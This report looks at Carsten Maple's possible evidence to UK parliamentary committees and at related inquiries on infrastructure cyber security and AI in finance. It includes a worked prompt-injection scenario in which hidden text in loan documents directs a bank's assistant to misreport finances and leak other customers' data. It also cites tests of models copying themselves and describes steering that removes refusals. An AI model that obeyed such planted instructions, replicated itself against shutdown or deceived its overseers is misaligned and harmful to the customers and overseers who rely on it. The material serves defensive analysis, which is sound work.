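# Carsten Maple's Evidence to the UK Parliament on Cyber Security and AI

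## Who Carsten Maple is and what evidence he has given

Carsten Maple is a professor of cyber security at the University of Warwick in England. His full title is Professor of Cyber Systems Engineering, and he works in WMG, listed as Warwick Manufacturing Group in the university's staff list, *Our People*. According to GASA's *Carsten Maple*, a speaker biography from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, he is also principal investigator of Warwick's Academic Centre of Excellence in Cyber Security Research and a Fellow of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. He is also involved in two large finance projects, one on trustworthy national identity systems and one on responsible AI. The information about the Turing fellowship comes from this biography and CSaP's *Professor Carsten Maple*, a biography from the Centre for Science and Policy in Cambridge, not from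 the institute itself.

Maple came to security from mathematics. According to *Professor Carsten Maple* (2014), a short biography from the Council of Professors and Heads of Computing, he took a mathematics degree at Leicester in 1994 and a doctorate in 1998, then joined the University of Luton as a lecturer in computer science. He became a professor in 2004, headed the computing department when Luton became the University of Bedfordshire, and rose to Pro-Vice Chancellor for research in 2010. His interests then were network security, distributed systems and cyberstalking, and he was a director of Bedfordshire's National Centre for Cyberstalking Research. At Warwick he moved towards connected devices and vehicles. He leads the transport work of PETRAS, a national research centre on the security of the "internet of things", everyday objects with a network connection.

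Several of his biographies also mention evidence to "government committees", but it is hard to establish what that evidence was. Parliament publishes most of what its committees receive, yet no transcript or submission in Maple's own name has come to light. Evidence is "in his own name" here if Parliament's record lists him as an author, co-author or witness. A submission from an organisation he works with counts only if it names him as a contributor, and his published research does not count.

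### How a committee takes evidence

A select committee is a group of MPs or peers that investigates a subject, takes evidence and reports with recommendations. An inquiry usually opens with a call for evidence. In 2023 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into the cyber resilience of critical national infrastructure (the systems a country cannot do without, such as energy, water, communications and finance). It asked for submissions of up to 3,000 words by 10 November, each with a short note on who was writing and why. The committee welcomed submissions from anyone who could answer its questions, according to *MPs launch inquiry into critical national infrastructure cyber resilience* (Worsoff, 2023). Submitting written evidence is therefore not much of an honour, since nobody needs an invitation to do it.

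Oral evidence is more selective because the committee chooses its witnesses. It questions them in a hearing and publishes a transcript with numbered questions. According to NCC Group, a security company that had contributed to the infrastructure inquiry, the committee holds a series of hearings, judges where the gaps are and then makes recommendations to the government. The government normally accepts some recommendations and turns down others. Its published reply, the government response, is due within two months by convention.

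Each piece of published written evidence has a reference number, which makes a named submission easy to trace. For example, Canhoto, Braganza and Tabaghdehi (2022), in *Connected tech*, wrote five pages for the Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, dated 19 July 2022, with the reference TEC0018. An entry for Maple would look similar. Individual contributors to an institutional submission are harder to trace, because the organisation is the author and may not name the people who drafted it. Some organisations do name them. Ahmed, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Connected tech*, answered the same inquiry on behalf of REPHRAIN, a national research centre on privacy and online harm, and listed all 18 contributors, who do not include Maple.

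To find out whether a committee used a submission, a reader has to check the committee's report. The contents page of UK Parliament's *Connected tech*, the report from that inquiry, follows the usual arrangement, with conclusions and recommendations on page 66, witnesses on page 71 and published written evidence on page 73. A listing under published written evidence shows only that the committee accepted the submission. A footnote with the reference number is stronger evidence of use because it ties a particular passage to a particular submission, and a quotation in the text is stronger still. A recommendation that matches a submission's request is weak evidence without a footnote, because others may have asked for the same thing or the committee may have thought of it independently.

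### The search for his name

UK Parliament's online catalogue *Positions* lists the posts that oral witnesses held when they appeared. It has thousands of entries, each with a count of transcripts but no personal names. None is for a "Professor of Cyber Systems Engineering" under the University of Warwick, Warwick Manufacturing Group or the Alan Turing Institute. This makes it less likely that Maple has appeared in his present job, but doesn't rule it out. Clerks enter the same organisation in several ways, and an appearance could be listed under Bedfordshire, PETRAS or the initials WMG.

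UK Parliament's *University of Warwick* lists twelve posts, including "Director of the Cyber Security Centre within Warwick Manufacturing Group", which has one transcript but no name attached. FOSI's *Carsten Maple*, a biography from the Family Online Safety Institute, gives his title as Director of Research in Cyber Security in WMG. The titles are similar, but they could easily belong to different people, so the entry alone gives no good reason to credit the hearing to Maple. The transcript would show who gave evidence.

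He was also absent from hearings where one might have expected him. The connected tech inquiry dealt with the kind of device that PETRAS studies. The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Connected tech* (2022) lists four witnesses at the first hearing, on 19 July 2022: Silkie Carlo of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, Lulu Shi of the Oxford Internet Institute, Leonie Tanczer of University College London and Antony Walker of the trade body techUK. On 11 October the committee heard from George Loukas, a professor of cyber security at the University of Greenwich, on a panel with people from NCC Group and Palo Alto Networks.

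Self-driving vehicles are closer still to Maple's transport research, but he sat on none of the panels described here. The opening panel in the Transport Committee's *Self-driving vehicles* was Steve Gooding of the RAC Foundation, the consultant Nick Reed and David Wong of the motor manufacturers' society. A transcript published by UK Parliament shows another panel of two developers of the technology, Alex Kendall of Wayve and Paul Newman of Oxbotica. On 16 November 2022 the Transport Committee questioned a road safety manager, a freight specialist and Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science policy.

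The infrastructure inquiry has the subject that best fits Maple. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Cyber resilience of the UK's critical national infrastructure* (2024) lists two panels for the hearing of 24 April 2024, with John Goodacre of Manchester and Richard Grisenthwaite of the chip designer Arm on the first, and Henry Harrison of Garrison Technology and the research scientist Vasilios Mavroudis on the second. Maple was on neither panel. His absence doesn't mean much, since a panel has room for only two to four people and the UK has many professors who could fill a seat.

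The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee held an inquiry into large language models, AI systems that are trained on very large amounts of text and can interpret and produce language and code. The committee's *Large language models* (2023) lists Jean Innes, the Turing Institute's chief executive, as the institute's witness at the first hearing, on 12 September 2023. Maple is not in the witness list of the committee's final report of February 2024, or in the list of contributors published with the institute's written response to the inquiry. His fellowship at the institute is therefore not a reason to treat its response as his.

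The other case is the Commons Treasury Committee's report on AI in finance, published in January 2026. Maple is not among its oral witnesses, but he may have submitted written evidence, which would fit his research on AI in finance.

Web searches find no written evidence to any committee under Maple's name. This is fairly weak evidence that he submitted none, because Parliament's site publishes submissions as separate documents, often under an organisation's name, and a search engine can easily miss a co-author. The list of written evidence for each inquiry is more reliable, and any submission the searches missed would most likely appear there.

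Parliament's database does not always name witnesses. The catalogue entry for UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2024), from the infrastructure hearing of 21 February 2024, lists "No witness name given" twice. In the transcript, the committee thanks two witnesses, a Professor Martin of the University of Oxford and the founding director of Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre. Searching the catalogue for either witness by name would have missed this hearing.

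Like select committees, public bill committees, which each examine a single bill, can call expert witnesses. The committee on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill heard witnesses on 3 February 2026. According to the official record, Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), they included the chief scientist of NCC Group and a vice-president of security at Amazon, and in the afternoon the data protection officer of a Glasgow health board and the minister for AI. A search confined to select committees would miss such evidence.

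### Anonymity and child safety

The most specific claim about Maple's evidence is in a biography that the University of Warwick published below his comment on online antisemitism, *Without the support of the service providers 'Internet ASBOs' face serious challenges*. According to it, he "has given evidence to government committees" on anonymity and on child safety online, but no committee, date or title is given. The CSaP profile has almost the same sentence, which looks like a copy rather than independent confirmation. The more recent GASA biography widens the subjects to safety, security, privacy and identity, which may reflect further evidence or just a rewrite.

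The phrase "government committees" could refer to bodies outside Parliament. In Britain, the government consists of ministers and their departments, while select committees belong to Parliament and spend much of their time criticising the government. Departments and police bodies have their own committees and working groups, which take advice from academics and often publish little of it. But people use the phrase loosely, so it could still refer to a select committee. It could also refer to an all-party parliamentary group, an informal association of MPs and peers that may run an "inquiry" and collect "evidence" without being a committee of either House.

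Maple probably gave his evidence on anonymity and child safety before the middle of 2016, and quite possibly during his Bedfordshire years, when online harassment was his main public subject. He was still at Bedfordshire in May 2014. His Warwick biography describes him as working with the Association of Chief Police Officers, which another body replaced in 2015, and with the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills, which the government abolished in 2016.

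This rules out the Commons Petitions Committee's November 2021 hearing on online abuse, which otherwise looked like a good candidate. The hearing followed a wave of petitions, including one from the celebrity Katie Price that had drawn almost 700,000 signatures. Clean up the Internet, a campaign group whose founder testified, said both panels discussed anonymity in some detail. But the hearing took place years too late, and the Turing Institute researcher in the transcript (UK Parliament, 2021) is Bertie Vidgen, not Maple.

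Maple had dealings with Parliament in the relevant period, but they did not involve giving evidence to a committee. On 18 April 2012 he spoke at a stalking awareness event in the House of Lords, according to the University of Bedfordshire's *University Cyberstalking Expert speaks at House of Lords* (2012). Hansard's *Tuesday 6th May 2014* (2014) records an MP telling a debate that he had consulted Maple, among other leaders in the field, and then using Maple's definition of cyberstalking. The speech shows a politician drawing on Maple's expertise, but Maple gave that advice privately to one member.

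Bedfordshire made a larger claim for the cyberstalking centre in REF's *Cyberstalking countermeasures adopted by Government bodies*, a case study for the Research Excellence Framework, the national exercise that grades university research. According to the university, official bodies based decisions, plans and training on the centre's work. These bodies included the chief police officers' working group on stalking and harassment, which would fit the term "government committee" rather well. The summary also mentions a change in UK law, without quite claiming that the research caused it. Universities write these case studies to win credit for their influence, so the wording deserves some caution.

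The antisemitism comment gives Maple's published opinion on anonymity from around the time he gave evidence to the committees, though what he told them may have differed. An all-party group had proposed banning repeat offenders from social media, modelled on the orders courts impose on sexual offenders. Maple thought this unworkable. A sexual offender under such an order has a liaison officer who meets him regularly and may notice that something is wrong, but the proposal did not make clear whether online offenders would have one. Without that officer, the authorities would learn of a breach only after it had happened, if at all, because there are many covert ways of getting online. Enforcement would also depend on the platforms changing how they register and authenticate users, which he doubted they would want to pay for.

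He also did not expect the ban to deter anyone, because most people who post abuse believe, wrongly in his view, that nobody can trace them. He preferred tougher sentences, and suggested that education and rehabilitation might do more good than a ban. But someone who is confident of never being caught has little reason to fear a longer sentence either, a difficulty he did not address.

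## Cyber security and digital infrastructure

Maple was not a witness at either of the hearings described here from the Commons inquiry into critical national infrastructure, and there is no known evidence from him on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. He may have contributed to a written submission from Warwick or PETRAS, if either sent one. The witnesses discussed many subjects he researches, but their statements should not be attributed to him.

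Two institutions Maple belongs to do appear in parliamentary records. The Turing Institute's witness in April 2024 was Vasilios Mavroudis, who helps to lead its research centre on AI for cyber defence, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Parliament's catalogue also lists an unnamed director of Warwick's Cyber Security Centre, who may well have been Tim Watson. Watson held that post, according to the undated Digiworld News article *Trustworthy Software Initiative to be based at WMG's Cyber Security Centre*.

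### The infrastructure inquiry

The first witness was Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security. He began by telling the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that there had been a lot of hype about planes falling out of the sky, but that systems people's lives depend on have strong back-ups. When the national air traffic computers failed in the summer of 2023, every plane in the air landed safely.

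The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, had changed his mind about infrastructure. The attackers got into the company's administrative systems but did not damage the pipeline. The company shut the pipeline down because it could no longer run its safety rotas or send invoices. On this view, an operator with a well-protected control room can still lose its service through an attack on an ordinary office computer. Sadie Creese, a professor of cyber security at Oxford, agreed only in part. She thought the weakest link could be anywhere, and advised organisations to defend people, processes and technology together.

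Creese also explained that attackers usually try the easiest route first, because defenders can learn from a secret method once they have seen it. Attackers may break in through weak software connected to the internet, buy stolen passwords, or trick an employee into handing over a password or opening an infected file. If these fail, they can blackmail an insider or get an accomplice hired. Once inside, they move through the network until they find their target.

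Some attackers hide on a network for years so that they can disrupt it later, which Martin called "pre-positioning". This was the most important news in his evidence. American officials had said that month that China had been hiding in aviation, water and energy systems for five years. Martin said that a year earlier he would have told the committee that China had no history of disruptive attacks on infrastructure. Creese thought MPs should assume that pre-positioning was already happening in Britain.

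Martin blamed old equipment for much of the weakness. No strategy can protect an organisation that runs a version of Windows Microsoft no longer supports. But updating software also carries a risk. In the SolarWinds operation, discovered in late 2020, Russian spies tampered with an update to the company's network software and gained access to the systems of customers who installed it.

Catching an intruder is hard because both detection methods have weaknesses. One method, according to Creese, looks for tools and behaviour that defenders have seen before, so it misses anything new. The other learns what normal activity looks like and raises an alert when something departs from it. This can catch new attacks, but it also produces false alarms, which take up a small security team's time. Martin gave an example of a false alarm from the 2019 election. Two days before the deadline to register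 to vote, use of the website jumped to 48,000 people when only 3,000 were expected. Officials held an emergency conference, and then found that the rapper Stormzy had told his followers to register.

Martin looked to the regulators to act. He cited finance as the model, because the Bank of England had worked with the banks and the security agencies on cyber risk since 2012, and he thought telecoms was improving. He said far less was public about regulation in energy and water, and suggested that the committee look into it. He admitted that his inside knowledge was three and a half years old.

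The witnesses in April put more of the responsibility on manufacturers. John Goodacre, who ran the government's Digital Security by Design programme, said that security is now mostly the job of whoever operates a system. He wanted to move that job back to the companies that build the parts, since there are far fewer of them. A product is secure "by default" if it arrives with unneeded features switched off, and secure "by design" if its makers chose components that limit the harm a flaw can do.

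His example was memory safety. A program with a memory error can read or overwrite data it should not access, and an attacker can use the error to take control. Richard Grisenthwaite, chief architect of the chip designer Arm, told the committee that such errors had caused about 70% of reported software vulnerabilities for many years. Researchers at Cambridge had developed CHERI, a technology that builds protection into the chip. It blocks these errors and can also isolate untrusted code, so that a malicious update could not read passwords held elsewhere on the machine. The government had put £70 million into the programme, but CHERI was not on sale in 2024, and Arm had only lent out several hundred prototype boards for testing.

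At a more basic level, operators had told Goodacre's workshops that many control systems send their commands unencrypted and do not even require a password. In official assessments, operators usually have to describe what they have done about access to their systems, which lets them answer with general reassurances. Goodacre wanted them to be asked instead whether they had eliminated unencrypted and unauthenticated access, which is a yes or no question. This is probably the most useful proposal in the two hearings, because a regulator could adopt it without waiting for new chips.

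The Cabinet Office's *Cyber resilience of the UK's Critical National Infrastructure (CNI)* names ransomware as one of the greatest threats, citing the attacks on South Staffordshire Water and Royal Mail. It describes a "sector-led" system in which a different department looks after each sector, the Deputy Prime Minister has overall responsibility and the NCSC gives technical advice. At least five other ministers share the work. The Cabinet Office presents this as an integrated approach, but a water company might reasonably be unsure whom to contact.

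Both Martin and the Cabinet Office treated AI as a problem for later. Martin said that only a handful of actors could turn the lights off, and that the country would need a different approach if AI gave many more people that ability. The Cabinet Office expected AI to make existing attacks faster and larger up to 2025, but thought it less likely to create wholly new ones. These judgements have dated quickly. By the end of 2025 the government's AI Security Institute was reporting that models could complete expert-level cyber tasks, which usually require ten years of experience, so the scarcity of skill that reassured Martin now offers much less protection.

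UK Parliament lists the inquiry as closing on 28 May 2024, just before the general election. The government has to reply only if a committee publishes a report, and it is unclear whether this committee published one, or sent a letter to ministers, before then. The transcripts remain public either way, and a later committee can draw on them.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Parliament returned to infrastructure security with a bill that had its second reading on 6 January 2026. It covers which incidents operators must report, lets regulators designate "critical suppliers" and lets ministers order an operator to disable equipment that threatens national security.

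PauseAI UK's submission to the bill committee, *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2026), argues that this leaves out the ways machine learning systems fail. PauseAI UK campaigns to pause the development of the most advanced AI, so it has an obvious interest in making AI look dangerous, but its case here is fairly technical and doesn't depend on the wider campaign.

The argument starts from the premise that engineers can trace a fault in ordinary software through code that somebody wrote. A machine learning system gets its behaviour from training, so the cause of a fault may be a statistical pattern that nobody specified or checked. The Bill, however, would have operators judge an incident by its effects, such as how many users it affected, how long it lasted and how large an area it covered.

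Suppose a model controlling a water company's pumps misreads an unusual pattern of demand and cuts the pressure for an hour. Few people notice, so the company treats it as a minor fault. Nobody warns another company that uses the same model. When the pattern appears there, on a hotter day and with more customers, the model makes the same mistake. PauseAI UK's example is more abstract but follows the same course.

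The group proposes counting an incident as significant if it involves a kind of machine learning failure new to the sector, even if someone caught it in time. The national incident response team would then have 72 hours to pass the technical details to the AI Security Institute, which could look for patterns and warn others. Under the Bill as it stands, the institute would not receive this information.

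An operator can't easily know whether a failure is new, so PauseAI UK suggests that regulators keep a shared register of known failures and that operators report whenever they are in doubt. This would produce many unimportant reports, the same problem Creese described with alerts, but that seems acceptable while such systems are new to infrastructure.

PauseAI UK considers shutdown the most important gap. Ministers could order an operator to switch a system off, but the Bill does not require the operator to have built a way to do so or to have a fallback. An operator whose service would stop without the system has a strong incentive to leave it running. The group would therefore require operators to be able to isolate such systems, to maintain essential functions at a basic level without them, and to regularly test that they can do both.

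The submission cites tests by the AI Security Institute as evidence that systems may become harder to switch off. In those tests, models' success at copying themselves rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. But the tests evaluated advanced models, so they provide little evidence about the software that runs a pumping station today. The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 is better evidence. One faulty update crashed about 8.5 million computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. AI had nothing to do with that failure, as PauseAI UK admits. The case for a fallback therefore applies to any system an operator cannot do without, and it is odd to limit the duty to machine learning.

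The submission also asks ministers to report on the law every two years, where the Bill allows up to five, and to attach actual duties to the label of "critical supplier". The two-year interval is easy to defend because the institute estimated that the length of cyber task a model can complete by itself was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, a five-yearly report would be badly out of date for most of the time before the next one.

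The bill committee was scheduled to sit until 5 March 2026. Other witnesses on its first day included the security firm Darktrace and techUK (Parallel Parliament, 2026). That afternoon, the committee heard from three regulators, including Ofgem's director of cyber regulation and artificial intelligence (Hansard).

One witness, John Child, a law professor at Birmingham, had argued that the Computer Misuse Act, Britain's main law against hacking, should give researchers a legal defence when they probe systems for good reasons. In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting)*, an MP cites Child's evidence by name in support of changing the Act. Another MP had tabled a clause that would make ministers review the question within twelve months. It is unclear whether anyone took up PauseAI UK's amendments in the same way, or whether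 the Bill has since become law.

### Maple's research on the same subjects

Maple's research overlaps with this evidence in several places, but the available descriptions cover its subjects without his conclusions. The University of Warwick describes the centre of excellence he leads alongside its Secure Cyber Systems Research Group, whose themes include resilient operations and building trust into supply chains "by design", which is close to Goodacre's language. We cannot tell from this whether Maple would put the cost on manufacturers, as Goodacre would, or what he thinks of CHERI.

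His PETRAS work on connected devices is relevant to Goodacre's complaint about control systems without passwords, since a networked pump or meter is also a connected device. The identity research is less directly relevant. Better proof of identity would help against the use of stolen passwords, which Creese described as a common way into a network. But the $9 million project GASA describes is about national identity systems that bring more people into the financial system. Proving who a bank customer is is a different problem from proving that an engineer may open a valve, even if some of the technology is the same.

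The closest Maple has come to a published position is his comment on banning abusers from social media, where he doubted that platforms would want to pay for stronger checks on their users. The same doubt applies to Goodacre's plan, because a chip maker has little reason to pay for protection that its customers cannot see. However, Maple was writing about social media, so his comment is weak evidence of his views on power stations.

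## Large language models and AI in finance

Maple is not known to have given Parliament evidence about large language models in his own name. His views on them have to be drawn from his research, which is all co-authored and mostly about finance.

*The AI Revolution* (Maple, Szpruch and colleagues, 2023) is a broad review of AI in finance. Maple is the first of its ten authors, three of whom worked for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave. A research grant had funded secondments from the FCA to the Turing Institute. The paper has a disclaimer that it does not represent the regulator's views.

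The fuller source on LLMs is *The Impact of Large Language Models in Finance* (Maple, Sabuncuoglu and colleagues, 2024), a Turing Institute report from the following year. Maple is one of its two corresponding authors, and the AI News article *Large language models could ‘revolutionsise the finance sector within two years’* calls him the lead author. The report also names 21 other contributors, from banks, regulators, a consultancy and a law firm, among others. Much of the text relays what people said at a workshop, so it would be wrong to treat every opinion in it as Maple's.

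### The workshop

The Turing Institute and HSBC surveyed the literature in the last quarter of 2023. They then invited people from banks, insurers, payment companies, regulators, government and the legal profession to a workshop, and 43 came. The organisers had sent them the survey's findings beforehand. Participants answered questions on an online polling tool while notetakers recorded the open discussion. The researchers then sorted the answers and notes by theme.

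About half the participants (52%) used LLMs at work for tasks such as summarising text, and 35% did not use them at work. Only 19% thought their employer's guidelines on LLMs were highly adequate, though the average rating was 3.7 out of 5. These percentages come from very few people. Some of the 43 participants can't have answered, because no whole number out of 43 comes to 52%. The percentages fit a group of 31, in which case the 19% is six people.

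Most participants said that financial firms already used LLMs internally, for example to train staff who deal with customers. Most also expected investment banking and similar services to adopt them within two years. People who accept an invitation to a workshop on LLMs are probably keener on them than their colleagues, so this forecast may have been optimistic.

Maple and colleagues concluded that the best LLMs were not yet reliable enough for anything beyond low-risk internal work, and were not suited to automating important decisions. This conclusion was about the models of early 2024 and may not describe today's.

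### How an attack on a bank's assistant works

On security, the 2024 report relies on a list of ten weaknesses from OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on software security. The first is prompt injection, which is possible because an LLM receives its owner's instructions and the material it has to work on as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. An attacker can therefore write instructions into the material, and the LLM may follow them.

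Suppose a small company applies for a loan and uploads its accounts. Someone at the company has added a few lines of white text on a white background, which the loan officer cannot see. The bank's software extracts all the text, including the hidden lines, and passes it to an AI assistant to summarise. The hidden lines are instructions to describe the company's finances as strong, look up other recent applicants in the same trade, and include their details in the confirmation email.

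If the assistant follows these instructions, the loan officer gets a favourable summary and may approve a bad loan. The company could also get its competitors' details if the bank lets the assistant search customer records and send emails, but not if the assistant can only write summaries.

Several other items on OWASP's list describe the mistakes that would make this attack worse:

- "Excessive agency" means giving the model more freedom to act than is safe, in this case the power to send emails.
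- "Insecure plugin design" covers the add-ons that connect a model to other software. Here, the add-on for searching customer records did not check whether the request was legitimate.
- "Insecure output handling" means acting on what the model writes without checking it. The email went out unread.
- "Overreliance" is the loan officer's mistake in trusting the summary.

OWASP calls the result "sensitive information disclosure". Attackers can exploit the remaining weaknesses without a malicious document. They can poison the training data, so that a fraud detector learns to treat certain payments as legitimate, or tamper with a component the bank gets from a supplier. They can also overload a model until the service fails, or steal the model.

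Workshop participants saw human review as the main defence, and expected banks to put "fire breaks" between an LLM's output and the business's use of it so that somebody could check. They did not see invented or biased answers as a major risk as long as people were helping to make the decisions. But they also worried about automation bias, the tendency to stop questioning a machine that is usually right. That tendency would make human review less reliable. To check the summary in the loan example, the officer would also have to read the accounts, which removes much of the point of having an assistant. It would be safer to deny an assistant that reads outside documents access to other customers' records.

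### Privacy and suppliers

Nearly half the participants were concerned about privacy and leaks. A model trained on customer records can memorise some of them and later repeat them to somebody else. Staff also use LLMs to take notes of meetings and calls. These notes may contain privileged information, which is hard to track once it is stored in one department's system.

Under data protection law, a customer can ask a bank to show or delete the data it holds on them. This is fairly easy with a database, but it is unclear how the bank would find or remove one person's data in a trained model. If the developer, the bank and the customer are in different countries, the bank also has to work out which country's law applies.

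Maple and colleagues raised a related concern in 2023 about insurers that set prices using people's social media accounts. Customers may not know that an insurer has collected the data, may be unable to correct it, and have no assurance that it will ever expire. One possible remedy is synthetic data, which are artificial records that resemble real ones. But the software that generates them needs real records, so the privacy risk remains.

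Both publications raised concerns about suppliers. In 2024 only a handful of companies could build and run the largest models. A bank can investigate a supplier's security before signing a contract, but a small bank has little influence over a multinational supplier. The 2023 paper focused more on the risks of many firms using similar models trained on similar data. Traders who get the same advice may all sell at once. If one bank wrongly rejects a customer, every other bank may do the same. The models are also most likely to fail in a crisis, because their training data may contain few extreme events.

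The 2024 report recommends that firms share safety concerns, attacks and good practice, and define when a person must review a decision. It calls for better benchmarks from researchers and internationally consistent rules from regulators. It also recommends exploring open models, which a bank can run on its own computers. This is in slight tension with another of its claims, that closed models are more secure because their developers mostly sign them officially, which lets a customer check where a model came from. Both points can be true, and a bank would ideally want both a signature, to protect against a tampered model, and a model run in-house, to keep customer data away from the supplier.

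The broader 2023 recommendations were that regulators should be proactive, apply strict rules only to high risks, and regulate the providers of algorithms as well as the financial firms that use them.

### Reading and changing a model's internal activity

Maple's later work includes a more technical approach to controlling LLMs. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for finding a concept such as honesty inside a model and then strengthening or weakening it. Maple is the last of nine authors, and the first, Lukasz Bartoszcze, also has a post at Warwick.

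As an LLM processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers give it pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a truthful and an untruthful statement, and subtract one set of activations from the other. The average difference over many pairs is a vector, *v*, which points roughly in the direction of truthfulness. To read the model, they check how far new activations point that way. To control it, they change the activations while the model is running:

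R′ = R + αv

Here R is the original activation, R′ is the changed one and α sets the strength of the push. A negative α pushes the model the other way, and neither direction requires retraining.

In tests on two small models, one method cut harmful outputs by more than 90% by redirecting the model's activity when it started to produce something harmful. But the same techniques can also remove protection. Another method reduced the rate at which a model refused harmful requests from 20% to under 1%. Anyone who can run the model on their own machine can do this. The 2024 finance report does not address this argument against open models.

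Control is also imprecise. If the truthful examples are mostly simple sentences, the vector may only make the model write simply. On some datasets, nearly half the examples moved in the opposite direction to the one intended. Applying the vector strongly can make the model less capable in general. Most of the experiments used small models. Bartoszcze and colleagues also cite early evidence that simple detectors of this kind are not enough to catch a model that is deceiving its users.

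A bank can change a model's activations only if it has access to the model's inner workings, which customers of closed models don't get. It would otherwise have to rely on its supplier or use an open model. The method also might not stop the attack in the loan example, because looking up a customer and sending an email are ordinary tasks for a bank's assistant.

### The Lords inquiry

The Lords Communications and Digital Committee was more concerned with criminals who use LLMs than with attacks on the models themselves. Its February 2024 report concluded that the most immediate security danger was that LLMs would make existing malicious activity easier and cheaper (House of Lords, 2024). The committee wanted faster work on cyber security, terrorism, child sexual abuse material and disinformation. Maple's finance research contains much less about criminal use. His 2024 report mentions criminals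 who pose as banks, but the weaknesses it lists are mainly in banks' own systems.

The committee and Maple were closer on assurance. The Lords report has sections on legal liability, testing of high-risk models, and accredited standards and auditing, while the finance report calls for models that outsiders can audit and a named owner accountable for each one. Neither text is likely to have drawn on the other. The finance report came out after the committee had finished, and Maple was not among the Turing Institute's witnesses. Those witnesses included Florian Ostmann, the institute's head of AI governance, who appears in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 17 October.

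In the government's reply of 17 April 2024, the technology secretary, Donelan (2024), agreed with the committee that LLMs would bring a transformation comparable to the invention of the internet. The Communications and Digital Committee was not satisfied with the reply. Among its complaints, it said that competition should be an explicit aim of AI policy and called the government's work on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating". The complaint about competition is the closest to Maple's research, given his concern about how few companies can build the largest models. The Lords did not debate the report until 21 November 2024, after a change of government (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024).

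The committee's judgement on security applied to the models of early 2024. By the end of 2025, the AI Security Institute was reporting that models could complete expert-level cyber tasks, so LLMs may now do more than make familiar crimes cheaper to commit.

### The Treasury Committee

The Commons Treasury Committee covered the same industry as Maple's research. In its *15th Report*, published on 20 January 2026, the committee warned that AI increased the risk of cyber attacks and that British finance relied heavily on a few American technology companies. It accused the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA of a "wait and see" approach. According to Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks*, the committee thought the regulators were exposing the public and the financial system to "potential serious harm" by not doing enough.

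This is close to the 2023 paper's advice that regulators should stop being reactive, which three FCA staff had helped to write. But the idea is common, and the resemblance is not evidence that the committee used Maple's work. In other respects, he and his co-authors were closer to the regulators. They wanted strict rules only for high risks, and in 2024 they suggested building on banks' existing risk frameworks.

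All three bodies rejected the "wait and see" charge in their responses, which the Treasury Committee released on 16 April in its *7th Special Report* (2026). They argued that existing rules already applied to AI, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026). The Treasury did accept that AI brings risks as well as large opportunities, as Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) notes.

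The Bank's reply came from Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, listed many activities, including a regular survey of firms, new supervisory priorities and a forum with industry. An industry taskforce that the Bank supports had also published two scenarios in which attackers use AI, for firms to test themselves against. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, had seen no sign that firms' use of advanced AI endangered it. The committee expected the risks to increase, perhaps rapidly, and had asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

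The MPs had told the Bank and the FCA to carry out AI-specific stress tests, which examine how firms would cope with a market shock caused by AI. Breeden agreed that stress tests were valuable but did not promise a separate test for AI. Instead, the Bank would study a range of AI scenarios and make sure its general stress tests covered them. It was also adding AI to its cyber and operational tests. This is reasonable if the scenarios are severe enough, but MPs will find it harder to check whether the Bank has done what they asked.

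The Bank was also working with other countries to simulate AI agents trading in financial markets, to find out when they might all behave alike and make a crisis worse. Maple and his co-authors had warned of much the same danger in their 2023 paper. Simulations of this kind would help show how serious the danger is, though the paper's recommendations did not include a stress test. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, gave the Bank some credit, saying it was "grasping the nettle to some extent", as Computer Weekly reported.

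The committee also demanded that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026. These are suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Designation lets the financial regulators oversee a supplier directly. This would help small banks that have no influence over a multinational, because a regulator has far more leverage than any one customer. The demand also fits the 2023 recommendation to regulate algorithm providers, although that recommendation was not limited to the largest firms.

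The regulators had published their rules for the scheme in November 2024, and the MPs could not see why the Treasury had been so slow to use it. On 1 April 2026 Breeden wrote that the Treasury had still not designated any companies and that its officials were gathering the evidence to decide. It is unclear whether the Treasury has designated any since.
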